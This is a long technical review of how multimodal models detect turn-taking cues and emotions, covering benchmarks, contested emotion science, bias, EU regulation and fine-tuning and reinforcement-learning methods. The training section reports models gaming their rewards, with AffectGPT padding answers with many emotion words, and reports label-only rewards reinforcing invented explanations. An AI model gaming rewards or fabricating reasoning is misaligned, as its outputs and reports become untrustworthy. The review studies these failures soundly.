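In conversation, people use each other's cues to decide when to talk. A speaker who drops her voice and looks at a listener is probably inviting him to speak, while one who pauses with her hand in the air probably isn't giving up her turn. *SocialOmni*, by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model can tell who is speaking, whether a certain person should start talking now, and what that person should say. For the second question, annotators chose 200 moments in clips from entertainment, work and daily life. The model received each clip only up to the chosen moment, with a description of the person, and answered yes or no.

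The correct answer was yes in 128 of the 200 cases, so a program that always answers yes scores 64.0%. The best of the 11 models, VITA-1.5, scored 65.5%. It identified at least 113 of the 128 moments to speak, so it was right about at most 18 of the 72 moments to stay quiet. In a meeting, it would interrupt at least three-quarters of the times it should wait. GPT-4o said yes only 49 times. It was right in 39 of those cases but missed the other 89 moments to speak.

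A rule based on silence is a harder baseline. Xie and colleagues tried programs that decide whether to speak or wait from the length of the pause alone, and the best reached 63.5%. On a measure that gives equal weight to speaking and waiting, a one-second rule scored 57.2 and the model OmniVinci 62.0. OmniVinci may therefore use something besides the pause, but the difference is slight for a test of only 200 moments. If so, the test does not show whether it uses a glance, a falling pitch or the wording of the last sentence.

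What a model chooses to say depends mainly on the words it is given. When Xie and colleagues had models reply at all 128 openings, three judging models rated GPT-4o's replies at 79 out of 100 when it had a transcript and 26 when it had only the frames. Qwen3-Omni's replies were rated 60 with sound and 19 with only the frames. The Gemini models in the study received no sound, so their low scores are weak evidence of what they could do in a conversation.

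*Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tests more recent models on a related decision: whether to help or stay silent when someone speaks near a device with an assistant. It uses 1,000 AI-generated clips. In one, a user asks what to do next with a wet painting. The teacher has just told the class to keep the board tilted and watch the paint flow, and a friend has mentioned the rain. A good answer tells the user to keep the board tilted and leaves out the rain.

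An answer earns half the credit if it is in the user's language and addresses the right request, and full credit if the help also fits the scene. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest of 30 set-ups, with 59.6 out of 100, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.2. Gemini 3.7 Flash addressed the right request in 74.4% of cases, but its help fitted the scene in only 42.6%. It scored 70.1 when the user revised a request in words and 41.9 when the request also depended on nonverbal information, such as a gesture. Gemini 4 Argon, the newer model, scored 64.0 and 34.9, so it was no better at using such information.

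Gemini 4 Argon was much better than Gemini 3.7 Flash at noticing when nobody was talking to it. In 18 pairs of clips, a person makes a request to the assistant in one version and talks to a companion in the other. Gemini 3.7 Flash made the same choice about whether to speak in both versions of 16 pairs, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 5. Replacing the sound with a transcript left the strongest models' scores the same or raised them, which suggests that they made little use of tone. The transcripts also included the companions' speech, so the models still had to work out whom each sentence was for.

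Both tests use recordings, and responding in a live exchange is harder in several ways. Xie and colleagues chose the moment at which the model had to decide, whereas a live assistant has to decide continually. Suppose that it checks once a second whether to speak, and wrongly says yes in only 2% of the seconds when it should wait. If the errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts at least once during a minute of someone else's speech is

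$$1-0.98^{60}\approx 0.70$$

A model that is given a whole clip has also seen how the scene ends before it answers. A live assistant has to interpret Ben's folded arms while the manager is still talking, before Ben stops taking notes. Its answer also changes what happens next. If it asks Anna whether something is bothering her, she can say that she is freezing, which corrects in one sentence a mistake that would count as a wrong answer in Motion2Mind. If it assumes she is hostile without saying so and replies more cautiously from then on, she has no chance to correct it.

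## What counts as a correct reading

Every accuracy score depends on an answer key. For pointing and gaze, researchers usually know the right answer because they placed the target themselves or asked the person in the photograph to look at it. Feelings are harder to establish. Ben might be disappointed about his lost project but show it only by lowering his brows for a moment, and the manager might think he is angry. "Disappointed" is then correct if the question is what Ben feels, "lowered brows" if it is what his face did, and "angry" if it is how he came across to the manager.

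Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that psychologists have often confused these questions. Many studies of "emotion recognition" asked people to label posed faces and treated the results as evidence that people can tell what others feel, even though the posers had no relevant feeling to detect. For some widely used sets, the photographers never mentioned an emotion and only gave instructions such as "wrinkle your nose and part your lips". Four sources, including NimStim, supplied the pictures for two-thirds of face perception studies between 2000 and 2020. GPT-4o's 86% on NimStim therefore shows that it can match such poses to their conventional meanings.

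Different kinds of test material lead to different answer keys:

| Material | Source of the right answer | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Posed photographs (NimStim) | The expression the poser tried to make | The model recognises conventional poses |
| Acted clips (CREMA-D) | The emotion the actor tried to convey | The model recognises a performance |
| Photographs from the web (AffectNet) | Annotators' impressions | The model agrees with the annotators |
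| Recordings coded for action units (BP4D) | Trained coders' notes on muscle movements | The model detects what the coders saw |
| Recordings with self-reports | What the people filmed said they felt | The model predicts reported feelings |

Only the last row concerns what someone feels, and few tests of multimodal models use such material.

### How often a scowl means anger

Many people, including many developers of emotion-reading software, assume that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption against the published evidence, asking whether people usually make the expected face when they feel the emotion (reliability), whether they rarely make it otherwise (specificity), and whether both hold across situations and cultures (generalisability).

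The evidence that people reliably make the expected face for an emotion was weak. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (The Times, 2019), Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Happiness isn't much easier to see. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 made a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is reputed to be the sign of real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

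Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the emotion. It matters a great deal in practice. Suppose that employees are angry in 10% of the moments when a camera checks their faces. They scowl in 25% of those moments, and in 5% of the others because they are concentrating or confused. The probability that a scowling employee is angry is then

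$$P(\text{angry}\mid\text{scowl})=\frac{0.25\times0.10}{0.25\times0.10+0.05\times0.90}\approx0.36$$

A scowl is evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 10% to 36%. But a program that reported anger for every scowl would be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time and would miss three-quarters of the angry moments.

There is little evidence from other cultures. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Ekman had asked members of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea to show the face they would make in various emotional stories. American students watched recordings of nine of them and chose from six emotion words. They picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 51% for anger and 18% for fear. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua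 New Guinea, interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat.

Short lists of answers also make people seem to agree more than they do. Most people who must choose among six emotion words call a scowling face angry, but participants in other experiments matched the same kind of face to stories about determination or puzzlement. Most tests of how models read faces use such lists, so they probably overstate the models' agreement with people in the same way.

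Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile without knowing the context. They argue that one facial movement can accompany many states and one state can produce many movements, not that facial movements are meaningless. They advise readers of emotion research to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement".

### The case for a reliable link

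The two sides in this dispute have drawn opposite conclusions from the same numbers. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) put the average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted expression at 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The strength of the reported emotion correlated with the strength of the expression at 0.30 on average. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their expressions.

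*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues that these results show a substantial link. It may be up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and it is larger than 76% of the effects found in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. The reply also objects to how some studies were selected. For example, the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement, and the meta-analysis excluded studies that compared the same person at different times. The reply argues that including them would have made the link stronger.

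The reply makes a good case that the link exists. But an effect that is large for social psychology can still be of little use for judging an individual. A correlation of 0.30 means that the strength of the expression accounts for about 9% of the variation in the strength of the feeling. The excluded comparisons within one person may matter for software, because an assistant that has worked with Ben for months could notice that his face looks different from usual, which a model given a single clip cannot do.

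Defenders of basic emotions have also revised their theory. In *Debate*, Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they now include gaze, voice, touch, and head and body movements among the signals. This brings them close to Barrett and colleagues, who recommend combining many measurements of a person and the situation.

Some of the researchers who defend a link between facial expressions and feelings have since collected far more data. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, showed 2,185 short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes to people mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The participants filmed their own faces and reported what they felt, producing 45,231 recorded reactions. The researchers then tried to use viewers' faces to predict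 the average feeling each video evoked.

A single reaction predicted the average feeling poorly, with a correlation of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Predictions from the average of many reactions reached 0.70 and 0.80. The reason is that people react to the same video in very different ways. One American's reaction captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American reaction, which limits the correlation to $\sqrt{0.145}\approx0.38$ however good the software is. If $r_1^2$ is the share that one reaction captures, the share that the average of $N$ reactions captures is

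$$r_N^2=\frac{N\,r_1^2}{1-r_1^2+N\,r_1^2}$$

With ten American reactions, the share rises to 63% and the limit to 0.79. A film studio that records a whole test audience could therefore learn a lot about how a scene makes people feel, but a multimodal model that watches only Ben has just one reaction to work with.

The 0.26 comes from comparing each face with other people's reports, so it only indirectly measures how well a face reveals its owner's feelings. Several of the study's researchers work for Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software. The researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, so the links are probably weaker when people aren't trying to be understood.

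Even professional actors don't always use the expected faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenes, such as one in which a biker comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Observers also judged the faces differently when they knew the scene.

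### Votes, dictionaries and drafts by other models

When nobody knows what the person felt, dataset makers usually ask several annotators and keep the most common label. *Facial Expressions and Emotion Labels Are Separate Initiators of Trait Inferences* (Stahelski, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that Ekman and Friesen identified the six classic expressions of basic emotions in the same way, by the labels that most participants chose, although some people called a scowling face disgusted rather than angry.

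A majority vote hides such disagreement, and this limits the score a model can meaningfully reach. Suppose that a test consists of clips like one of Ben frowning, which 70% of viewers would label "angry" and 30% "disgusted". The best a model can do is always give the more popular answer. It will still be wrong whenever the annotators of a particular clip happened to vote the other way. With three annotators, the chance that at least two choose "angry" is

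$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784$$

The table compares this ideal model with a new viewer, who chooses "angry" 70% of the time.

| Annotators per clip | Ideal model | New viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |

A model that scored 95% on the version with three annotators would have to be predicting accidental votes, most likely because it had seen the labels in training. On this version, the ideal model beats a typical person by 17 points using only information about which answer is popular. A model that outperforms people on this kind of test may therefore be better at predicting the majority opinion but no better at telling what Ben feels.

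Using more annotators makes the answer key more stable, but no closer to what the person in the clip felt. Some researchers also remove the clips on which annotators disagree most. For E3mo-Bench, Gao and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to rate each of 400 clips and kept the 383 with high agreement. This raises the ceiling on model scores, but it also removes some of the ambiguous behaviour that a model would meet in real conversations. Social Signal Bench instead keeps such clips and gives more weight to labels the raters were surer of.

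A reference book can replace some of the annotators' judgement. The answer key to Motion2Mind is based on a dictionary for general readers by Joe Navarro (2018), a former FBI agent. Lee and colleagues divided its explanations into 2,050 possible meanings, and annotators had to choose one of these or mark the cue as meaningless. This makes the labels consistent, but a list of possible meanings doesn't show how often each one is true. An annotator who thinks that Ben folded his arms to stop himself from interrupting has to choose the nearest listed meaning. Psychologists agreed with the finished key on about four cues in five, so a score of 95% would mostly show that a model had learned to match the annotators or the dictionary.

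Models increasingly draft the answer key. In Motion2Mind, a Qwen2.5 model described the clips, GPT-4o mini turned the descriptions into lists of cues, and software discarded cues that resembled nothing in the dictionary. Human checkers could reject cues that Qwen had invented, but cues it had missed were unlikely to enter the test. The benchmark may therefore contain too few of the cues that such models miss.

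Gao and colleagues used a longer process, in which Qwen3-VL described the visuals in each clip and Audio-Flamingo-3 described the audio. GPT-5.4 compared the two descriptions, identified conflicts and prompted both models to revise their descriptions, then drafted a list of emotions with reasons. For 2,141 of the 2,524 clips, people verified these draft labels instead of writing their own. The researchers had also used the drafts to choose the clips, keeping only those whose draft contained enough emotion words from a published list.

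Checking a label drafted by a model is easier than labelling a clip from scratch, and it makes a large dataset affordable. But many descriptions can fit an ambiguous face, so a person may accept "wistful and resigned" when they might have written "tired" themselves. The answer key then leans towards the drafting model's vocabulary, which helps that model and related models when they take the test. Researchers could measure this effect by having a second group label a sample of the clips without seeing the drafts, then comparing the two keys.

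### Differences between groups of people

A reading can also depend on who is in the picture. The clearest evidence on race comes from specialist programs rather than multimodal language models. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran official photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial systems. On average, Face++ gave Black players about twice the anger score of white players, and Microsoft's system gave them about three times the contempt score. The difference in Face++ remained when players smiled equally broadly, while the difference in Microsoft's system disappeared as the smiles became wider. All the players were men, so the study could not test for differences between the sexes.

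In the results of Akben and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 8 points lower on the multiracial version of the Eyes test than on the original, but people scored 9 points lower. This is mildly reassuring, because the newer test may simply be harder. The model could still do worse on the faces of some races, because these averages don't show its scores for each race.

The evidence suggests that cultures differ mainly in how strongly people show their feelings. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people around the world produce largely the same expressions, with some cultural variation. In one of the studies, Japanese and American students watched distressing films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students hid their feelings behind smiles, while the Americans'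 expressions stayed the same. A study of online video quoted by MindBlog (2020) found that 70% of the variation in which expressions accompany which situations, such as weddings and sports matches, was common to all 12 world regions it covered. This supports a shared repertoire of expressions, but the study linked faces to situations, not to what people reported feeling.

When Cowen and colleagues trained a system to predict feelings from the faces of people in one country, it did worse in the other, because Japanese participants expressed emotions such as joy and disgust much less intensely. Most of the difference disappeared after they adjusted for each country's usual intensity. Without such an adjustment, a model trained mainly on American faces would probably rate a delighted Japanese viewer as only mildly pleased. The Japanese results are less certain because they come from just 61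 people.

A majority vote cannot correct a bias that the annotators share. If most of them see anger too readily in Black men's faces, the answer key will contain that error, and a model that repeats it will score higher than one that doesn't. Researchers can avoid this by comparing faces that make the same movements, as Rhue did with smiles, or by using self-reports. Liu and colleagues found that 45% of the papers they reviewed did not mention ethics or risks.

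The preamble to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) criticises emotion-reading systems for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Software that told Ben's manager he looked angry would therefore probably be illegal in the EU. The ban does not cover detecting a smile or a raised voice unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, and the Act does not count fatigue or pain as emotions. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as the face and voice, so it would not cover a system that judged Ben's mood from a transcript alone.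 In other settings, such as with customers, the Act permits emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk.

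## Training models to read people

To train a model to read people, developers usually fine-tune a general multimodal model on existing labeled recordings. The simplest training data pairs each clip with one emotion word. Later methods add a written explanation, reward the model when a program confirms its answer, or show it a better and a worse answer to the same question.

### From labels to questions and answers

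To fine-tune a language model on a labelled dataset, researchers first rewrite each label as a question and an answer. A clip from *Friends* with the label "anger" becomes the clip, its subtitle, the question "Which emotion does the speaker show?" and the answer "anger". Training then raises the probability that the model gives to each word $w_t$ of the answer by reducing the loss

$$L=-\sum_t \log p(w_t\mid \text{clip and question},\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

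If the model gives "anger" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.6. At 0.9, it is 0.1.

Developers can fine-tune a model without retraining all of its weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, they freeze a large table of weights $W$, train two thin tables, $A$ and $B$, and add the product of $A$ and $B$ to $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If $A$ has 64 columns and $B$ has 64 rows, together they hold about 0.5 million.

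*Emotion-LLaMA* (2024) describes an early multimodal model trained in this way to name and explain emotions. Automatic tools selected and described its training clips, which came from a pool of more than 70,000 unlabelled film and television clips. AffectGPT (2025) was trained on about 31,000 clips and has a small module that combines sound and picture before the language model processes them.

According to *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Emotion-LLaMA had too little training data and depended on a separate program to find the face, and that program's mistakes affected every later step. The successor model takes whole frames, gives the sound 64 tokens instead of one, and learns first from labels, then from explanations. The researchers trained 71 million weights, less than 1% of the total, in about three hours on four graphics processors. Training on explanations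 raised the model's average score on 18 test sets only from 66.1 to 66.6.

### Explanations that cite action units

A label alone doesn't show the model which part of the face matters, so many developers train it to write an explanation before the label. Action units are useful in these explanations because other software can check them. For *TAG*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 310,000 such examples from the training sets of RAF-DB, FERPlus and AffectNet. One program detected the action units in each photograph, and another located them on the face. A Qwen model then used the photograph and the detected units to write an explanation with boxes around up to three regions.

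If the Qwen model picks the wrong emotion, the researchers remove it from the options and ask again until the model picks the right one. An explanation from the third attempt may therefore justify one of the few remaining options rather than describe the face.

Fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on RAF-DB from 56.8% to 89.0%. Accuracy still reached 87.0% without the boxes that mark relevant regions in the training text, so the boxes account for only two of the 32 points gained. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on labels alone, so it is unclear how much the rest of the explanation contributed.

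Two other studies suggest that descriptions can help. Wang and colleagues' specialist system uses Gemini's notes on each clip. Adding these notes raised its accuracy by five points, while doubling the labelled clips from about 4,000 to 8,300 raised it by 1.2 points. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for End-to-End Affective Computing* (2025), Luo, Long and colleagues had a model describe the sound and picture of each clip, then fine-tuned it with these descriptions in the prompt. Accuracy on a five-point sentiment scale rose from 52.1% to 59.1% on one Chinese collection, but by only 0.1 to 3.1 points on three others.

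### UniFER: explanations, then rewards

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate text that others have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check the final number. Researchers have applied it to emotions by treating the dataset's label as the right answer. Zhang and colleagues, who built FERBench, used both methods to turn Qwen2.5-VL-7B into UniFER-7B.

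Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each of the 359,189 photographs in their training collection, along with its correct label and a short list of typical signs, such as a frown and downturned mouth corners for anger, and asked it to reason towards the label. They discarded explanations that broke the required format, ended in a different label or mentioned a blurry picture. This left 229,394 examples, or 64%, for ordinary fine-tuning.

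In the second stage, the model generated a group of answers for each photograph. Every answer earned one point for the right label and one for the right format. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the whole group to calculate its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

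Suppose the model writes four answers about a photograph labelled "sadness", all in the right format. Two end in "sadness" and two in "neutral", so the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The format points don't affect the advantages because all four answers earned them. With three answers right and one wrong, the advantages would be +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that photograph.

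For a group of $G$ answers, training then maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the previous one. The sum grows when the model makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The clip function limits each step. With $\epsilon=0.2$, for example, making a good answer more than 20% more likely brings no further benefit. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from its previous version.

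The table shows accuracy on FERBench, in per cent.

| Model | RAF-DB | FERPlus | AffectNet | SFEW 2.0 | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.7 | 67.5 | 35.7 | 44.6 | 53.8 |
| After training on explanations | 86.8 | 74.1 | 47.2 | 51.5 | 67.0 |
| After reinforcement learning (UniFER-7B) | 88.7 | 76.5 | 48.5 | 52.7 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 34.3 | 44.3 | 54.7 |
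| InternVL3-78B | 72.7 | 62.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.0 | 68.3 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 61.6 |

UniFER-7B scored 14 points higher than a model from the same family with ten times as many parameters. About 13 of the 15 points it gained came from the explanations, and 1.8 came from reinforcement learning. It gained 26 points on RAF-DB but eight on the film stills of SFEW 2.0. On AffectNet, it only matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.

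UniFER-7B's lead over GPT-5 is smaller than FERBench suggests. Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which scored 74.1% on RAF-DB, 67.8% on FERPlus and 46.9% on AffectNet. UniFER-7B beats those scores by about 15, 9 and 2 points respectively. GPT-5's FERBench results were far lower, which strengthens the suspicion that FERBench's pictures did not reach the model intact.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

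A reward for the right label does not check the explanation. Suppose that the photograph labelled "sadness" shows a man with downturned mouth corners and dry eyes, and that the model's four answers are these:

| Explanation | Label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The mouth corners turn down | Sadness | +1 |
| Tears run down his cheeks | Sadness | +1 |
| The mouth corners turn down, but only slightly | Neutral | −1 |
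| He is smiling faintly | Neutral | −1 |

GRPO applies one advantage to the whole answer, so training makes the invented tears more likely and the accurate description in the third row less likely. *EmoAgent-R1* (2026) criticises GRPO for treating filler words and decisive steps alike, although its own reward covers only the label and the format. *DSPO* argues that rewarding labels reinforces invented reasoning and teaches models shortcuts that fail on new material.

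Lin and colleagues measured this effect. After fine-tuning, the boxes in their model's explanations scored 46.7 out of 100 for overlap with the detector's action-unit regions. Reinforcement learning with rewards for label and format raised accuracy on RAF-DB from 89.0% to 90.2%, but lowered the overlap to 43.5. When the researchers added a reward for overlap, accuracy rose to 92.8% and overlap to 60.2. However, the overlap reward depends only on where the boxes are, and the detector makes mistakes.

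A model's explanations can imitate its training text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, UniFER-7B correctly labels a man's face as sad after comparing its observations with "the provided guidelines", but the question printed with the example contains no guidelines. UniFER-7B most likely learned the phrase from its training explanations, which Gemini wrote after receiving a list of typical signs.

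Having a model explain its answer can even lower its accuracy. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five rewards on AffectGPT, using 1,000 clips for which people had freely chosen the emotion words. Rewards for matching those words worked best. The only reward that lowered the score was based on a second multimodal model's judgment of which explanations fitted the video better. The researchers suspect that this judge was unreliable, but their score also counts only emotion words, so it would miss any improvement in the explanations. When they trained the model to answer without an explanation, its score rose.

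AffectGPT also learned to exploit the reward by listing many emotion words. The scoring rule did not penalize synonyms, and each additional word might match one of the annotators' choices. Lian and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for long lists. One version of this penalty multiplied the reward by 2/8 if the annotators chose two words and the model listed eight. This stopped the long lists and lowered the score only from 68.4 to 67.8. *MER-R1* (2026) identifies a related weakness in rewards based on F1, which let a model gain recall at the expense of precision, or the reverse.

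*Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) directly targets the model's explanation in training. It adds a reward for using cues from picture, sound and text, and a penalty that discourages the model from inventing a cue in one source because another suggests it.

### Do the cited action units matter?

An explanation can name action units that are present on the face but did not affect the model's label. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, test for this by intervening inside the model. Their small system converts a face into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each action unit, and predicts only from that list. They set one number to zero, as if the face did not show that movement, and check whether the prediction changes. One score is the share of interventions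 on relevant units that change the prediction, and the other is the share of interventions on irrelevant units that leave it unchanged.

The test requires knowing which units should matter. Pain is a convenient case because a standard scale defines it by action units:

$$\text{pain}=AU_4+\max(AU_6,AU_7)+\max(AU_9,AU_{10})+AU_{43}$$

Facial signs of pain include lowered brows, raised cheeks or tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, and closed eyes. Huynh and colleagues trained and tested a system on 48,398 video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain, always testing it on a person left out of its training.

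| Measure (0 to 1) | Ordinary training | Training with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the units used and the pain scale | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Prediction changes when a relevant unit goes | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Prediction stays when an irrelevant unit goes | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Detecting pain (0.5 is guessing) | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The ordinary system detected pain slightly better, but it relied mostly on units that are not in the definition of pain, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

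Huynh and colleagues then added a small language model that writes the explanation, and tested it on videos of emotions. When they only trained it to name the active units, removing a unit made its name disappear from the explanation just 6% of the time. When they suppressed the names of inactive units, the name disappeared 62% of the time. The improvement comes from this built-in restriction, not from the language model learning to describe its own reasoning.

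The method also depends on a correct table of action units and emotions. When the researchers scrambled the table, the system learned to follow the scrambled version. The system recognises emotions poorly, with an F1 of about 0.2 over seven classes, and writes formulaic sentences. Most multimodal models have no such list of action units, so the test does not work directly on UniFER-7B or Gemini. Editing the photograph, for example by smoothing out a frown, would work with any model, but Huynh and colleagues leave that to future work.

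### Pairs of better and worse answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on two answers to the same question, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. It compares the model's probabilities $p$ with those of a frozen copy, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and reduces the loss

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

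The two models start out identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes $\log 4$ and, with $\beta=1$, the loss falls to 0.22.

The two answers can have the same label and differ in a single cue. For the woman who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, both answers could conclude that she is upset, but one could mention a flat voice and the other a trembling one. Training on this pair would discourage the model from inventing the tremble, while a reward for the label alone would not. But someone has to know which cue is false, and the results of Lian and colleagues suggest that another model may not identify it reliably.

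*Don't Let the Video Speak* makes training pairs without a judge by swapping soundtracks, though for everyday sounds rather than emotions. The researchers combine the picture of one clip with the sound of another and ask the model what it hears. The better answer describes the new soundtrack, and the worse one describes the picture. In a second kind of pair, the caption stays the same and the soundtrack changes, which teaches the model to make a caption less likely when the sound it describes is missing. The researchers made the pairs from 5,000 clips and trained only the part of the model that connects sound to the language model. They report fewer invented sounds in three models.

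The same approach might work for tone of voice. The actors in RAVDESS speak matched sentences, so researchers could swap the voice without changing the words.

### Where the training material comes from

Peng and colleagues combined 12 datasets with about 129,000 clips, which gives a good picture of what researchers have available.

| Source | Share of clips | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Films and television | 57% | MELD, from *Friends* |
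| YouTube videos | 19% | CMU-MOSEI |
| Videos from the wearer's point of view | 13% | E3 |
| Actors in a laboratory | 8% | IEMOCAP |
| Mixed Chinese videos, including interviews and talk shows | 3% | CH-SIMS v2 |

Actors therefore perform the emotions in about two-thirds of the clips. In staged recordings, researchers control the sentence and the intended emotion. Films add settings, relationships and several people at once, but their actors also want the audience to understand them. Talk show guests speak for themselves, though they know they are on camera.

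Long recordings of conversations would contain more of the hesitations, half-smiles and meaningless movements that models misread. Meta's Seamless Interaction dataset, released in 2025, has more than 4,000 hours of face-to-face interaction between more than 4,000 people. Such recordings show how a listener reacts while someone else talks, which a four-second clip of one speaker cannot. But labelling thousands of hours of recordings is expensive.

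Simulation provides exact labels for pointing, but part of the gain from training on simulated pointing disappeared on real photographs. For feelings, simulation provides labels only for the expression or tone it produced. EmoS, trained on synthetic dialogues, did much worse on real conversations.

### New datasets and newer models

In *R1-Omni*, Zhao, Wei and Bo (2025) give the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning helps on unfamiliar material. They fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 580 clips with written explanations, then rewarded it for the right label and format on 15,306 clips, mostly from films. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same original model on the labels of the larger set. On RAVDESS, which neither model had trained on, R1-Omni scored 43.0% and the comparison model 29.3%. Some of the gain may have come from the written explanations, which only R1-Omni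 had trained on. The explanations R1-Omni produced were also unreliable in the test by Zeng and colleagues.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, reinforcement learning on FERPlus raised accuracy on that dataset by 10.5 points, but on RAF-DB and AffectNet by only 0.5 points each. Neither of those two was entirely new to the model, which had learned from their training photographs in the first stage.

Peng and colleagues tested several models on the nine datasets in MER-UniBench, a benchmark from AffectGPT's developers, and on nine other datasets. The table gives average scores. Those for the other nine datasets were calculated from the published results.

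| Model | MER-UniBench | Nine other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (general) | 67.2 | 38.3 |
| AffectGPT (trained on emotion) | 74.8 | 33.5 |
| HumanOmni (trained on videos of people) | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Emotion-LLaMAv2 (trained on emotion) | 78.5 | 54.7 |

AffectGPT scored higher than the general model on its own developers' benchmark but lower elsewhere. HumanOmni scored 75.4 on MAFW, a film collection used in its training, but 7.4 on the sentiment of YouTube speakers in CMU-MOSI. Emotion-LLaMAv2 came first on both halves, but it had trained on other clips from most of the same datasets, so its lead is weak evidence of how well it would do on unfamiliar recordings.

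Newer general models can also outperform emotion-tuned ones after the same training. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on the same datasets. Emotion-LLaMA trailed Qwen2.5-Omni at telling positive clips from negative ones by 4 to 12 points on three of four datasets, and led by about 4 on the other. Emotion-LLaMA is built on LLaMA 2, a language model from 2023, and its emotional training did not make up for the older language model.

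On MME-Emotion, Peng and colleagues report recognition scores of 39.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26.3 for R1-Omni, 25.1 for Emotion-LLaMA and 11.9 for AffectGPT, even though Gemini received no sound. Emotion-LLaMAv2 scored 43.3, so an emotion-tuned model can beat a larger general one. These comparisons include no models released after 2025. For a developer with labelled recordings of the relevant people and situations, fine-tuning a recent general model is probably a better starting point than adopting an older model trained on film clips.
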